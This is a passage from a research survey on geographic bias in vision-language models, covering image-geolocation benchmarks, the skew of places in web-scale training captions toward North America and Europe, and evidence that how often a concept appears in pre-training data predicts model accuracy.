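For some photographs, the model must answer in words. It earns credit for each level of the address it gets right, starting with the largest area and stopping at the first mistake. If the country is already known and there are five levels from province down to street, a model that gets only the province and city right scores 40%. Without web search, ten models averaged 61.2% on the YouTube photographs and 18.5% on those from Bilibili.

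Models scored an average of 42.7 points higher in some areas than in others, although the abstract has "up to" 42.7%. The gap for OpenAI's o3 was 55.8 points. Web search made the gap slightly wider because it helped more on the YouTube photographs.

However, any difference between the two video sites could contribute to this gap. For example, Bilibili's video makers may choose harder puzzles. Two Chinese models, GLM-4.5V and Skywork-R1V3, also scored 37 and 20 points lower on the Bilibili photographs. That would be expected if those photographs were harder, but Chinese developers may also train their models largely on pictures from the West. The YouTube average is also uncertain, since the reported percentages imply that only about 26 YouTube photographs called for an answer in words.

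For the rest, models had to give coordinates, and the gap depended on how much error was allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 1 km of the true location for 58% of the YouTube photographs and 2% of the Bilibili ones. Within 200 km, the figures were 86% and 53%. So for many of the Chinese photographs, the model found roughly the right area but not the exact spot. EarthWhere also has 500 panoramas for which models choose between four countries, but Qian and colleagues give no regional results for these.

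### How little of the test data is African

*From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on a larger collection called IMAGEO-Bench. Its main set has 6,152 street photographs from 123 countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 92.4% of them and the right city for 44.1%, and half of its guesses were within 4.2 km of the true location.

Li and colleagues mapped accuracy for countries with more than 20 images. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect in North America, Russia and Australia. All ten models did well on the United States, Australia and Western Europe, but were less accurate in countries that Li and colleagues describe as underrepresented. They published maps rather than regional averages, so we can't compare the size of these gaps with those in FairLocator.

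The collection is also too uneven for firm conclusions about Africa. Europe accounts for 52% of the images and Africa for 2.4% (148 images), which is enough for at most seven African countries to appear on the maps. A model could also get every African image wrong and still score 97.6% overall.

This imbalance is common in geolocation research. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) found that 77% of the locations in YFCC4k, a test set of Flickr photographs, are in North America and Europe, and 1.7% are in Africa.

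*Regional biases in image geolocation estimation* (Salgado Uribe, Bosch and Chenal, 2024) tested a neural network built for geolocation, rather than a vision-language model, on photographs that volunteers had contributed to SenseCity Africa. The network too often placed African photographs in rich Western countries, which is consistent with where its training images came from. Unlike answering "Lagos" for other Nigerian cities, this error gets even the continent wrong. GPT-4o usually gets the continent right. In FairLocator, it did so for 95% of the Nigerian images and 83% of the African images in the Breadth set.

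IMAGEO-Bench shows another pattern in its second set, 2,929 photographs of shops, parks, hotels and other places across the United States. The models had to give coordinates as well as an address, and the longitudes they guessed clustered near the middle of the country even when the photographs came from near the coasts. Li and colleagues suggest that models choose a central longitude when they can't find a clear clue. This limits how far off the answer can be, so it may be a sensible guess, just as "São Paulo" can be for an unidentified Brazilian city.

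### Large cities and the countryside

National averages can hide large gaps within a country. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) introduces KoreaGEO, a set of 1,080 Street View images from South Korea. It divides the country into four groups by economic output and population density: Seoul, its satellite cities, other large cities such as Busan, and smaller cities and rural counties. Each group has 270 images, split equally among nine kinds of place, such as residential areas, landmarks and transport hubs.

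On average, the ten models tested placed 37.4% of urban scenes and 13.6% of rural ones within 20 km of their true location. When the models misplaced photographs of other cities, they often answered Seoul. This preference can produce respectable scores because a quarter of the images are from Seoul. Most of the city lies within 20 km of its centre, so a program that always gave the centre of Seoul would score roughly 25% without using the picture. The ten models scored between 28% and 42%.

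Wang and colleagues also measured entropy, but did not divide it by $\log_2 n$. It ranged from 1.91 for Alibaba's Qwen2-VL 72B to 5.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that named $2^H$ cities equally often would have an entropy of $H$, so these scores are equivalent to naming about 4 and 33 cities equally often. Qwen2-VL had 28.8% of its answers within 20 km, little better than the Seoul-only program.

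HyperCLOVA X, a model from the South Korean company Naver, had the same problem. It came within 20 km for 37.7% of the images, the same as GPT-4o, and concentrated its answers on fewer cities, with an entropy of 2.38 against 3.85. The models' accuracy was 28% on images without text, 34% on those with Korean text and 42% on those with foreign text, most of which was in the Latin alphabet. The models may read Latin letters better, but foreign-language signs may also be more common in well-known parts of large cities.

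Gemini 1.5 Pro also does poorly at naming towns in rural America, even though the United States is the country with the best results. Huang and colleagues gave it 50 Street View images from five small towns, including Woodstock in Vermont and Galena in Illinois. It recognised the United States every time but named the right town only about 3% of the time, compared with 57.7% for ten large American cities. Naming a small town is inherently harder, however, because there are many more of them to choose from.

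Naming just the country avoids that problem. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail?* (Bharadwaj, Vashist and colleagues, 2026) tested nine downloadable models on this task, each with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer. The images were 49,997 screenshots from the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, single frames from 68,269 YouTube videos, and 50,000 street images from Mapillary, a site where the public uploads pictures. CLIP, SigLIP and Qwen3-VL 4B (itself one of the nine) each labelled the images as urban or rural, and the results are averaged over the three sets of labels.

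The figures below show how often Qwen3-VL 4B named the right country. It was the most accurate model on the first two collections and close to the best on the third.

| Collection | Urban | Rural | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGuessr | 83.8 | 68.5 | 15.3 |
| YouTube videos | 68.8 | 41.5 | 27.3 |
| Mapillary | 51.3 | 44.8 | 6.5 |

All nine models were more accurate on urban images than on rural ones in all three collections, but the size of the gap varied greatly. The gap is least certain for the Mapillary images, where the urban and rural labels from the three labelling models differed most. For several of the tested models, the standard deviation of urban accuracy on these images across the three sets of labels was above 5 points, about as large as the gap.

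Bharadwaj and colleagues report accuracy by climate but not by continent. They kept only the images on which all three labelling models agreed, between 15% and 36% of each collection. Qwen3-VL 4B was less accurate on tropical scenes than on temperate ones in every collection. Its accuracy was 44% against 75% on the GeoGuessr images, 52% against 60% on the videos, and 19% against 55% on the Mapillary images.

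Boreal scenes, from cold northern forests, were harder than temperate ones in the first two collections but the easiest of all on Mapillary. Bharadwaj and colleagues say boreal scenes were easier than tropical ones on Mapillary because tropical climates cover dozens of countries that look alike, while boreal forests lie in only a few northern countries. A guess that is 300 km off is likely to land in the wrong country in West Africa but not in Siberia. So a model can have lower country accuracy in Africa than in Russia even if its guesses are equally close in both.

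The errors partly support this. On the GeoGuessr images, 42% of Qwen3-VL 4B's wrong answers named a country that borders the right one, but 48% were at least three borders away. A weaker model, LLaVA with the Vicuna language model, named a neighbouring country in only 8.5% of its errors.

The scoring may also have lowered accuracy for some countries, especially those with two common names. An answer had to match the country's listed name exactly, apart from capital letters, so "Czechia" would get no credit if the list had "Czech Republic".

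### Whether gaps shrink as models improve

For FairLocator's four models, the accuracy gap between regions depends on how precise the location has to be. This table gives the gap in points between the "Western Europe and Others" group and Africa in the Breadth set, with each model's overall accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Continent | Country | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 39.5 (44.4%) | 30.9 (21.4%) | 19.8 (11.8%) |
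| Llama 3.2 11B | 14.6 (79.3%) | 30.3 (60.1%) | 20.2 (35.3%) |
| GPT-4o | 12.8 (90.1%) | 24.5 (81.3%) | 26.8 (67.2%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.1 (95.6%) | 20.0 (84.6%) | 9.7 (61.9%) |

Models that were more accurate at naming continents had smaller geographic gaps, and the same was true for countries. This is partly because a model that already names the right continent for 99% of Western images can hardly improve on them, but can still improve on African images.

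No such pattern appears for cities. GPT-4o was the most accurate model overall but had the largest gap between cities, while Gemini was almost as accurate and had the smallest. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap, but a model can have both. With only four models, this is weak evidence about a trend.

The more accurate of the nine models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested didn't have smaller urban-rural gaps either. On the YouTube videos, the gap was between 13 and 17 points for the four least accurate models and between 24 and 27 for the three most accurate. On the Mapillary images, it was below 4 points for the four least accurate and between 5 and 7 for the three most accurate. The GeoGuessr images showed no clear trend. The larger gaps don't mean that better models were less accurate on rural images. They were more accurate on both kinds of image, but the improvement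 was greater on urban ones. As with recognition on Dollar Street, models that do poorly everywhere have little room for a large gap.

Stronger models may be less prone to over-prediction. In KoreaGEO, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 most often came within 1 km of the correct location, and they also spread their answers over the most cities. Smaller models from the same period, such as GPT-4.1 nano, named far fewer. High entropy alone doesn't prove that the stronger models were less biased, as LLaVA's scattered guesses about Australia show, but here the models with more varied answers were also more accurate.

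A limited search found no breakdown by region for any leading model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether the gaps between regions are smaller in these models. Recent tests mainly report overall scores. *GeoAgent* (2026), in which models look for clues by moving through street images, found that Gemini 3.0 Flash named the right city 50.1% of the time. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came within 200 km of the true location for 26.5% of the EarthWhere images tested.

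*GeoContext* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 and four other models spot false claims about where a photograph was taken. Its reference places come from Wikidata, a public database that is unlikely to return places without English-language coverage. An overall score on such a test may therefore leave out many of the places where a model is weakest.

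## How places are represented in web-scale training data

Shankar and colleagues found an uneven mix of countries in ImageNet and Open Images. Such imbalance is harder to measure in the training data of vision-language models, which consists of hundreds of millions or billions of image-caption pairs. Very few of these pairs come with a reliable location, so researchers have to infer locations before they can count them.

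### Why places are hard to count

Cameras can store coordinates in an image file, but pictures gathered from the web have often lost them. The web address is a poor substitute, because a site registered in one country can show pictures from anywhere. The remaining source of information about where a picture was taken is its caption.

Captions can be an unreliable guide to which places appear in images. Some place names are ambiguous. "Cambridge" can refer to a city in England or one in Massachusetts, and "buffalo" can refer to a city in New York State or an animal. Many captions, such as "Kitchen and dining space", mention no place. Others mention things that the picture doesn't show. A caption about a family in their house in Kenya may accompany a portrait that doesn't show the house, so counting captions with the words "house" and "Kenya" does not give the number of pictures of Kenyan houses.

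Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) show in *Flickr Africa* that searching for a country's name can return pictures taken elsewhere. They searched Flickr for the name of each African country and checked the results against the coordinates of the pictures that had them. Only 5% of the pictures found with "Chad" came from Chad, while 55% came from the United States, presumably because Chad is also a man's name. "Guinea" mostly returned pictures from Papua New Guinea and the United States. Coordinates are also an incomplete guide, because only 7% to 26% of the pictures had them, depending on the country, and Flickr users can change or remove them.

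### Inferring the country from the caption

Basu, Bahl and colleagues, in *Where Do Images Come From?*, developed a method of geo-profiling, which means estimating which places a dataset's images come from. They start with captions that contain the name of a common object, such as "house", and proceed in four steps:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the caption and extracts the main place name, or answers "no" if there isn't one.
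2. A program looks up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a public database of place names and their countries.
3. Gemini reads the caption again, now with these candidates, and names a country.
4. A separate classifier discards the pair if the picture doesn't show the object.

One of their example captions is "Four Bedroom House In Ntinda For Rent". A search for country names would miss it, but Ntinda is a suburb of Kampala, so the method can assign the picture to Uganda. The database helps with obscure places, and the rest of the caption helps Gemini choose between places that share a name.

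For the last step, crowdworkers looked at about 600 pictures per object and marked whether the object was visible in each one. Basu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors of these pictures. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for zero-shot classification with CLIP.

They compared the method with string matching, which searches a caption for any name in the database. The table gives precision (what share of the assigned countries are right) and recall (what share of the captions that mention a place are assigned the right country).

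| Test captions | String matching, precision | String matching, recall | Full method, precision | Full method, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 real web captions | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 57,000 captions with a new place name swapped in | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with low GDP | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

String matching missed most of the places in the real captions. In the other two sets it found most of them, but more than half of its answers were wrong. Most of the improvement over string matching comes from Gemini, which had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.92 on the real captions even without the database. The database helped more with the swapped-in names, which include towns of 10,000 people from all over the world, raising recall from 0.83 to 0.91.

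The Wikipedia sentences test whether the method misses places in poor countries more often than places in rich ones, which would make poor countries look rarer in the data than they are. A recall of 0.91 suggests that this is not a large problem, but the method may do worse on web captions from poor countries because captions are less tidy than Wikipedia's prose.

Inferring the country from the image does not require a caption, but it is less accurate. GeoCLIP, a geolocation model, had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.64 on images whose real captions mention a place. Counts made this way would also include the model's own geographic errors.

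### Which countries and continents appear

Basu and colleagues applied their method to three datasets with English captions. Re-LAION2B-en is the English part of a cleaned-up version of LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion image-caption pairs. Both Re-LAION2B-en and DataComp-1B draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. CC12M has 12 million pairs, which Google collected with its own software. The team chose 20 common objects and scenes, such as kitchens, cars, beaches and flags, and sampled up to a million captions per object or scene from each dataset.

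More than half of the captions in each dataset mention no place (55.1% in Re-LAION, 57.6% in DataComp-1B and 58.0% in CC12M). In Re-LAION, the share of captions without a place is 13% for islands but 88% for toilets, so the insides of homes are among the hardest subjects to count by place. The results below cover only captions that mention a place, so they will differ from the true distribution of the pictures if people in some countries leave out the location more often than people elsewhere.

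The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0% of the located captions. Fifteen countries account for 71% to 77%, depending on the dataset, and 12 of those 15 are the same in all three datasets. The table gives each continent's percentage of located captions and also includes Spanish and Hindi captions from the multilingual part of Re-LAION.

| Continent | Re-LAION, English | DataComp-1B | CC12M | Re-LAION, Spanish | Re-LAION, Hindi |
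|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 2.8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 40.9 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 92.6 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| South America | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 26.4 | 0.2 |

South America has the smallest share of the English captions, at 1.8% on average, compared with 3.8% for Africa. Relative to population, however, Africa is more underrepresented. It has almost a fifth of the world's people, so its share of captions is about a fifth of what it would be if captions were proportional to population. South America has about a twentieth of the world's people, and its share is roughly a third of the proportional amount.

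The distribution also depends on the object. In Re-LAION, Europe accounts for 61% of the located images of houses, North America for 69% of those of valleys and Asia for 40% of those of jewellery. Images of kitchens are especially uneven, with 0.2% from South America and 1.7% from Africa. The United States has about nine times Morocco's population, but the sample contained more than 200 times as many pictures of kitchens from the United States (30,818, compared with 144 from Morocco).

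The number of captions for a country correlates strongly with its GDP, with an average correlation of 0.82 across the three datasets. In Re-LAION, the correlations with population (0.26), GDP per person (0.22) and number of internet users (0.34) are much weaker. For houses, however, the correlation with GDP is only 0.28.

The 0.82 correlation probably overstates how closely captions follow GDP in most countries. Populous countries tend to have large economies, so if the countries' caption ranking matched their GDP ranking this closely, its correlation with population would likely be higher than 0.26. This suggests that 0.82 is a Pearson correlation, not a rank correlation. Extreme values affect a Pearson correlation most, and the United States has both the largest economy and the most captions. The figure is therefore weaker evidence about differences between smaller economies, such as whether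 Ghana appears more often than Bolivia.

### Comparison with the real world

A country's share of the pictures of an object should be judged against how much of that object the country has, since a landlocked country, for example, has no sea beaches. Basu and colleagues therefore compared the captions for eight of their objects with real-world statistics, such as the number of households for houses and the length of the coastline for beaches. They called a country over-represented if its share of the captions was at least 1.5 times its real-world share, and under-represented if it was less than two-thirds of that share.

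On average, 33.8% of countries were under-represented in Re-LAION and 32.4% were over-represented. The United States was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented. For pictures of houses, 47.5% of countries were under-represented and 14.5% were over-represented.

Some of the real-world figures are poor standards of comparison. The comparison for mountains, in which 56.2% of countries came out as under-represented, uses average elevation. Andorra is much higher on average than the United States, but that is no reason to expect more pictures of mountains from Andorra. Jewellery exports are also a doubtful guide to where people wear or photograph jewellery. The results for houses and roads are more convincing because they use the number of households and the size of the road network. For roads, 23.9% of countries were under-represented.

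### A count that puts China first

A different method gives a different ranking. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, searched the captions of an earlier LAION dataset for country names and the matching adjectives, such as "France" and "French". China came first with 1.78 million images, followed by France (1.71 million), the United States (1.67 million) and India (1.59 million). The United Kingdom came eleventh with 0.66 million, whereas it ranked second in all three datasets that Basu and colleagues studied.

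The main reason is probably that this search doesn't count a city or state unless the caption also names the country. One Re-LAION caption advertises a detached house in "Southfields, Rochester", which an English reader would recognise as a place in Kent. People rarely add the country when they write for readers at home. For English captions, those readers are mostly in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, so the search is likely to miss many pictures from these countries. The choice of objects may also contribute, since the search covered all captions and not just 20 objects.

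The search also produces false matches. "French" can describe a type of door, and "china" can mean porcelain. A name of several words matches if each word appears anywhere in the caption, so "Wildlife of Africa and South America" could count as South Africa. The ten countries for which Girrbach and colleagues give exact figures appear in at most 3% of the roughly 376 million captions, so most captions do not affect the ranking.

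This count is still very uneven relative to population. Australia has half as many images as India but about a fiftieth of the people. Girrbach and colleagues also find that countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia have few images for their populations. The top-ranked countries differ between the two methods, but the same parts of the world are scarce in both.

They also found that 36% of the images whose captions mention the United States show a person, compared with 24% for China. Two countries with similar numbers of images can therefore differ in what those images show.

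### The language of the captions

The language of the captions strongly affects which places appear. In Re-LAION, South America's share rises from 1.6% with English captions to 26.4% with Spanish ones. Asia has 93% of the located Hindi captions and 70% of the Japanese ones. Basu and colleagues translated the non-English captions into English before extracting the places, so translation errors may affect the figures, but they could hardly explain differences this large.

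Dataset builders who keep only English captions lower the share of some regions in the data. Adding captions in other languages mainly raises the share of places where people speak those languages. Africa stays below 4% in all seven sets of captions, three in English and one each in Spanish, Greek, Hindi and Japanese, but none of the four added languages is widely spoken there. Tests with French, Arabic, Portuguese or Swahili captions would show how much of Africa's low share comes from the focus on English.

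### More pictures do not always mean more variety

A thousand nearly identical pictures of a country may teach a model less than a hundred varied ones. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score:

$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

CLIP turns each of the $N$ pictures into a vector, and a table records how similar every picture is to every other. The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of this table divided by $N$, and indicate how many separate directions the pictures vary in. The score is 1 if all pictures are identical and $N$ if they have nothing in common. A score of 9 means roughly as much variety as nine completely different pictures.

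For each object, countries can be ranked by number of pictures and by variety. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp-1B. In Re-LAION, it ranged from 0.25 for apartments to 0.93 for valleys. Norway has 715 pictures of roads with a variety score of 8.8, while Mexico has 274 with a score of 14.0. The Norwegian pictures mostly show roads through scenery, and the Mexican ones include more people and cars.

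The moderate correlation suggests that the number of pictures from a country doesn't fully measure what a model could learn about it. But the calculation leaves out any country with 100 or fewer pictures of an object, and these are the places where scarcity is worst. It also relies on CLIP to judge similarity, so if CLIP is worse at telling apart pictures from some countries, those pictures will look less varied than they are.

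### Who takes the pictures

The pictures of a country also depend on who took them. Naggita and colleagues compared four African countries with four European countries of similar population, and found 15 to 41 times as many geotagged pictures for the European ones. Switzerland had 129,518 and Sierra Leone 7,303. Switzerland also had slightly more than South Africa, which had the most of any African country.

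In a sample of 2,000 Flickr pictures per country, classified by where the photographers said they lived, foreigners took 2.7 times as many pictures as locals in Sierra Leone and 4.4 times as many in Djibouti. In Switzerland, locals took more than foreigners. This contrast is partly a result of the sample, which came mostly from Flickr's early years. In the full collection, foreigners took 4.3 times as many pictures as locals in Sierra Leone and 1.4 times as many in Switzerland. The method also counts people from Sierra Leone who live in London as foreigners when they photograph a visit home.

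Naggita and colleagues expected more nature pictures from Africa because of the many foreign photographers, but the African and European samples had very similar content. About 78% of the pictures were outdoors and 90% showed public places. If the other 10% showed private settings and this share holds for each country, there are about 700 such geotagged pictures for Sierra Leone and 13,000 for Switzerland. Dollar Street tests models on household objects, so web pictures are a poor source of training examples for the photographs on which models have shown large gaps.

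### Places in text

Generative vision-language models also learn about places from text, because they contain a language model. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2, a language model with published training data. A few countries appear far more often than most others. China has 441 million mentions, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million.

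Countries rank differently when mentions are counted per resident. Luxembourg has about ten mentions per resident and France about three, while Brazil and China both have about one for every three residents. A small rich country can therefore be rare in the data overall but well covered for its size. It is unclear whether the total or the per-resident count matters more for a model. The total limits how much the model can learn about a country, but a large country also has more cities and landscapes to learn.

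In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 860,000 documents from CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web text, by the place they are about. Of the English documents with a location and cultural content, such as food, holidays or social norms, 18% are about the United States, 8% about India and 4% about the United Kingdom. These documents are less geographically concentrated than the English image captions, although cultural documents and captions for 20 objects are not directly comparable.

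In other languages, one country often dominates. Brazil accounts for 74% of the located Portuguese documents and Ethiopia for 73% of the Amharic ones. Spain accounts for 32% of the Spanish documents and Mexico for 13%, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. As with captions, adding a language improves coverage of the places where people speak it, but not in proportion to population.

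India is the most frequent location across all languages combined. This ranking is not a good guide to CulturaX as a whole, because Sahu and colleagues sampled 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each of the other languages. The sample therefore gives small languages much more weight than they have in the full collection, and India has many languages.

Sahu and colleagues also looked at the data for later training stages, which turn a pre-trained language model into an assistant. About 65% of the pre-training documents had cultural content, compared with 12% of the examples for teaching a model to follow instructions, 18% of those for aligning it with people's preferences and under 1% of those for reasoning. Some of this drop comes from the method, because they tagged whole pre-training documents but only the prompts from later stages, and a long document has more room to mention a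 place or a custom than a short prompt. Still, the later data contains a great deal of mathematics and code, which gives a model few opportunities to learn about places.

### Cities and undisclosed datasets

These counts all cover countries or larger regions. A limited search found no published city-level counts for Re-LAION, DataComp-1B, CC12M or LAION-400M. The available counts can show that Nigeria is rare, but not how often Lagos appears compared with Nnewi, a city GPT-4o never named.

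Counting images by city seems feasible. The first step of Basu and colleagues' method already extracts a place name from each caption, and they have published their code. But the method's precision has been measured only for countries. Placing a caption in the right Springfield is harder than placing it in the United States, and a caption that mentions only a country can't be assigned to a city. Naggita and colleagues published Flickr data that lists a city for each geotagged picture, although their paper reports totals only by country.

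Their results do show that pictures are unevenly spread within countries. They matched the pictures to estimates of local wealth and found that in most African countries the pictures come mainly from areas of middling wealth. In Algeria they come mostly from richer areas in the major cities, and in Madagascar from poorer areas along main roads near national parks. A country with many pictures may therefore have hardly any from some of its towns.

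Less is known about the undisclosed datasets behind the leading commercial models. Basu and colleagues expect some overlap with the public datasets but say it is unclear how far their findings apply. The similarity between CC12M and the two Common Crawl datasets suggests that other English web collections have a comparable imbalance. *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024) offers indirect support, because it found a shared geographic skew in two families of language models trained on different text. But a company that licenses pictures, buys street imagery or collects data in many languages could have a very different geographic mix. Researchers who study a model with undisclosed training data have to rely on a proxy for frequency, such as a city's population or its Wikipedia page views.

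## Whether pre-training frequency predicts accuracy

The uneven spread of places in training data can explain the accuracy gaps only if models do better on whatever appears more often in that data. The evidence that they do is strong for objects but weaker for cities and countries, because most researchers who measured accuracy by place did not count how often each place appears in the training data.

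### How captions teach a model about places

A contrastive model learns about places from captions that name them. Take a photograph of a tiled house front with the caption "Evening in Porto". If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to caption $j$ as the match for image $i$, training pushes the image's vector in the direction

$$y_i - \sum_j p_{ij}\, y_j$$

Contrastive training pulls an image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch, most strongly from those the model scores as likely matches. If a photo of a house in Porto is in a batch with captions about houses in Lisbon and Seville, the model has to learn what distinguishes Porto from those cities.

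Few such comparisons involve rare places. In CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs, a city named in one caption out of ten million appears in about one batch in 300. If the rest of its country is also rare, that caption may be the only one from the country in the batch, and the model can match it to its image by recognising the country alone. This kind of training does little to teach the model to tell the country's cities apart.

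Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, tested how much text contributes to what a model learns about location. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas for reading information out of a model's internal vectors. A probe multiplies an image's vector by a set of weights to estimate latitude and longitude. The team fitted the weights on images with known coordinates and left the model itself unchanged. They scored the estimates with

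$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \hat z_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

where $z_i$ is the true coordinate, $\hat z_i$ the estimate and $\bar z$ the average coordinate. A score of 1 means perfect estimates, and 0 means that the probe does no better than always giving the average location.

For landmarks and street scenes, models trained with text scored up to about 0.8. Averaged over landmarks and 40 groups of Flickr pictures, the larger models trained with text scored above 0.4, while models trained on images alone mostly scored below 0.3. The models trained with text could locate pictures of signs and writing to some extent, but the image-only models could not.

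The models had also trained on different images, which could account for some of the difference. Locatelli and colleagues therefore compared models trained on the same collection of image-caption pairs from Common Crawl. MetaCLIP, a contrastive model, used the captions. DINO and MAE learned from the images alone, DINO by matching different views of the same image and MAE by filling in hidden parts of images. The table gives their scores on landmarks.

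| Model | Uses captions | Parameters | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP | Yes | 87 million | 0.53 |
| MetaCLIP | Yes | 300 million | 0.70 |
| MetaCLIP | Yes | 600 million | 0.73 |
| DINO | No | 300 million | 0.26 |
| DINO | No | 1 billion | 0.39 |
| DINO | No | 7 billion | 0.56 |
| MAE | No | 300 million | 0.11 |
| MAE | No | 1 billion | 0.14 |

The comparison at 300 million parameters favors MetaCLIP, which trained for more than six times as many steps as DINO and MAE. But the largest DINO model used more computing power than any of the MetaCLIP models and still scored well below two of them. Models therefore learn about location very efficiently from captions, but they can also learn without them, since DINO improved steadily with size.

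A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Locatelli and colleagues took Qwen2.5-VL 3B's vector for one landmark and replaced the numbers most closely tied to location with those from another landmark's vector. When half of the numbers came from a photograph of the Trevi Fountain, the model described an Egyptian pyramid as the "Step Pyramid, Rome, Italy". The information can therefore affect the answer, but across 208 pairs of landmarks and target locations, the replacement changed the location in the answer while keeping the landmark's name in at most 11% of cases.

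They also report the probes' median error in kilometres by continent:

| Model | Europe | Asia | North America | Africa | South America | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (large) | 828 | 1,950 | 2,001 | 2,441 | 8,152 | 5,258 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 753 | 1,546 | 1,768 | 1,866 | 3,965 | 7,259 |

These errors are weak evidence about the effect of pre-training frequency. About two-thirds of the landmark images used to fit the probes came from Europe, compared with about 1% each from Africa and Oceania. When a probe has little information about where a landmark is, its estimate moves towards the average location of those images, which increases the error most for places far from Europe. The errors also don't follow the number of captions. North America has over ten times as many English captions as Africa in Re-LAION, yet Gemma's error is almost the same for both. Oceania has slightly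 more captions than Africa but nearly four times the error.

### Too little knowledge, or a preference for common places

A place's rarity in the training data can lead to errors in two ways. A model may have learned too little about the place to recognise it, or it may pick up the clues but favour places that were common in the data when those clues are ambiguous.

Bayes' rule shows how strong such a preference can be. For an image $I$ and two cities A and B,

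$$\frac{P(A \mid I)}{P(B \mid I)} = \frac{P(I \mid A)}{P(I \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how likely the visible evidence is in each city. The second compares how common the cities are, regardless of the picture. Suppose A has 90 times as many captions as B, and a photograph shows a combination of paving and street lamps that is ten times as likely in B as in A. The odds are then $\tfrac{1}{10} \times 90 = 9$, so a model that follows the rule assigns A a probability of 90%. It would favor B only if the evidence were more than 90 times as likely there.

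Answering A is reasonable if photographs reach the model in the same proportions as the captions, because nine out of ten with this paving and these lamps then come from A. But in a test with equal numbers of photographs from each city, ten out of eleven with these features would come from B, and the model would get all of those wrong.

If a test has 100 photographs from each city, and only 20 of those from B contain evidence strong enough to overcome the preference, the model answers "A" 180 times. It gets all 100 photographs from A right and 20 from B, an accuracy gap of 80 percentage points. This gap could occur even if the model had learned at least as much about B's appearance as about A's.

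If the preference is the cause, a simple remedy is to divide each city's probability by its relative caption count. The 90% and 10% from the first photograph then become 1 and 10, so the answer changes to B. This requires reliable probabilities and known counts, and chatbots usually provide neither. It also doesn't help a model that has never learned what B looks like.

In theory, this preference should affect generative models more than contrastive ones. A generative model learns which words are likely given the image, so common city names have an advantage. The similarity that a perfectly trained contrastive model assigns to an image and a text $T$ is instead

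$$\frac{x\cdot y}{\tau} = \log\frac{P(I,T)}{P(I)\,P(T)} + \text{constant}$$

This measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Dividing by $P(T)$ removes the effect of how common the text is, so the perfect model would choose city B in the example. Real models only approximate it. Even so, CLIP was much less accurate on Nigerian cities than on American ones in FairLocator, which suggests that a preference for common names isn't the only cause.

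### Accuracy and frequency for thousands of concepts

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that pre-training frequency predicts accuracy. The researchers collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests of classification, image search and image generation. Most were objects, animals, scenes or activities. They counted how often each concept appeared in five training datasets with between 3 million and 400 million image-caption pairs, and compared the counts with the accuracy of models trained on those datasets.

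To search the captions, they reduced words to their basic form and indexed which captions contained each word. A concept of several words counted if all its words appeared anywhere in the caption. To search the images, they used RAM++, a model that tags what pictures show, and gave it GPT-4's descriptions of the concepts. The final count included only pairs in which both the caption and the image matched the concept. Requiring both matters because captions and images often differ. They had no concept in common in 5% of pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of pairs in YFCC-15M, which comes from Flickr.

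They tested ten CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text. Across all of them, performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count $n$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about $b$ points. The phrase "exponential data" in the title refers to this pattern, in which steady improvement requires exponentially more examples. The table gives the average classification accuracy, in per cent, for concepts in each range of counts.

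| Training data and model | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| CC-12M, ResNet-50 | 12.9 | 21.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 | 50.4 |
| YFCC-15M, ResNet-50 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 34.3 | 40.0 |
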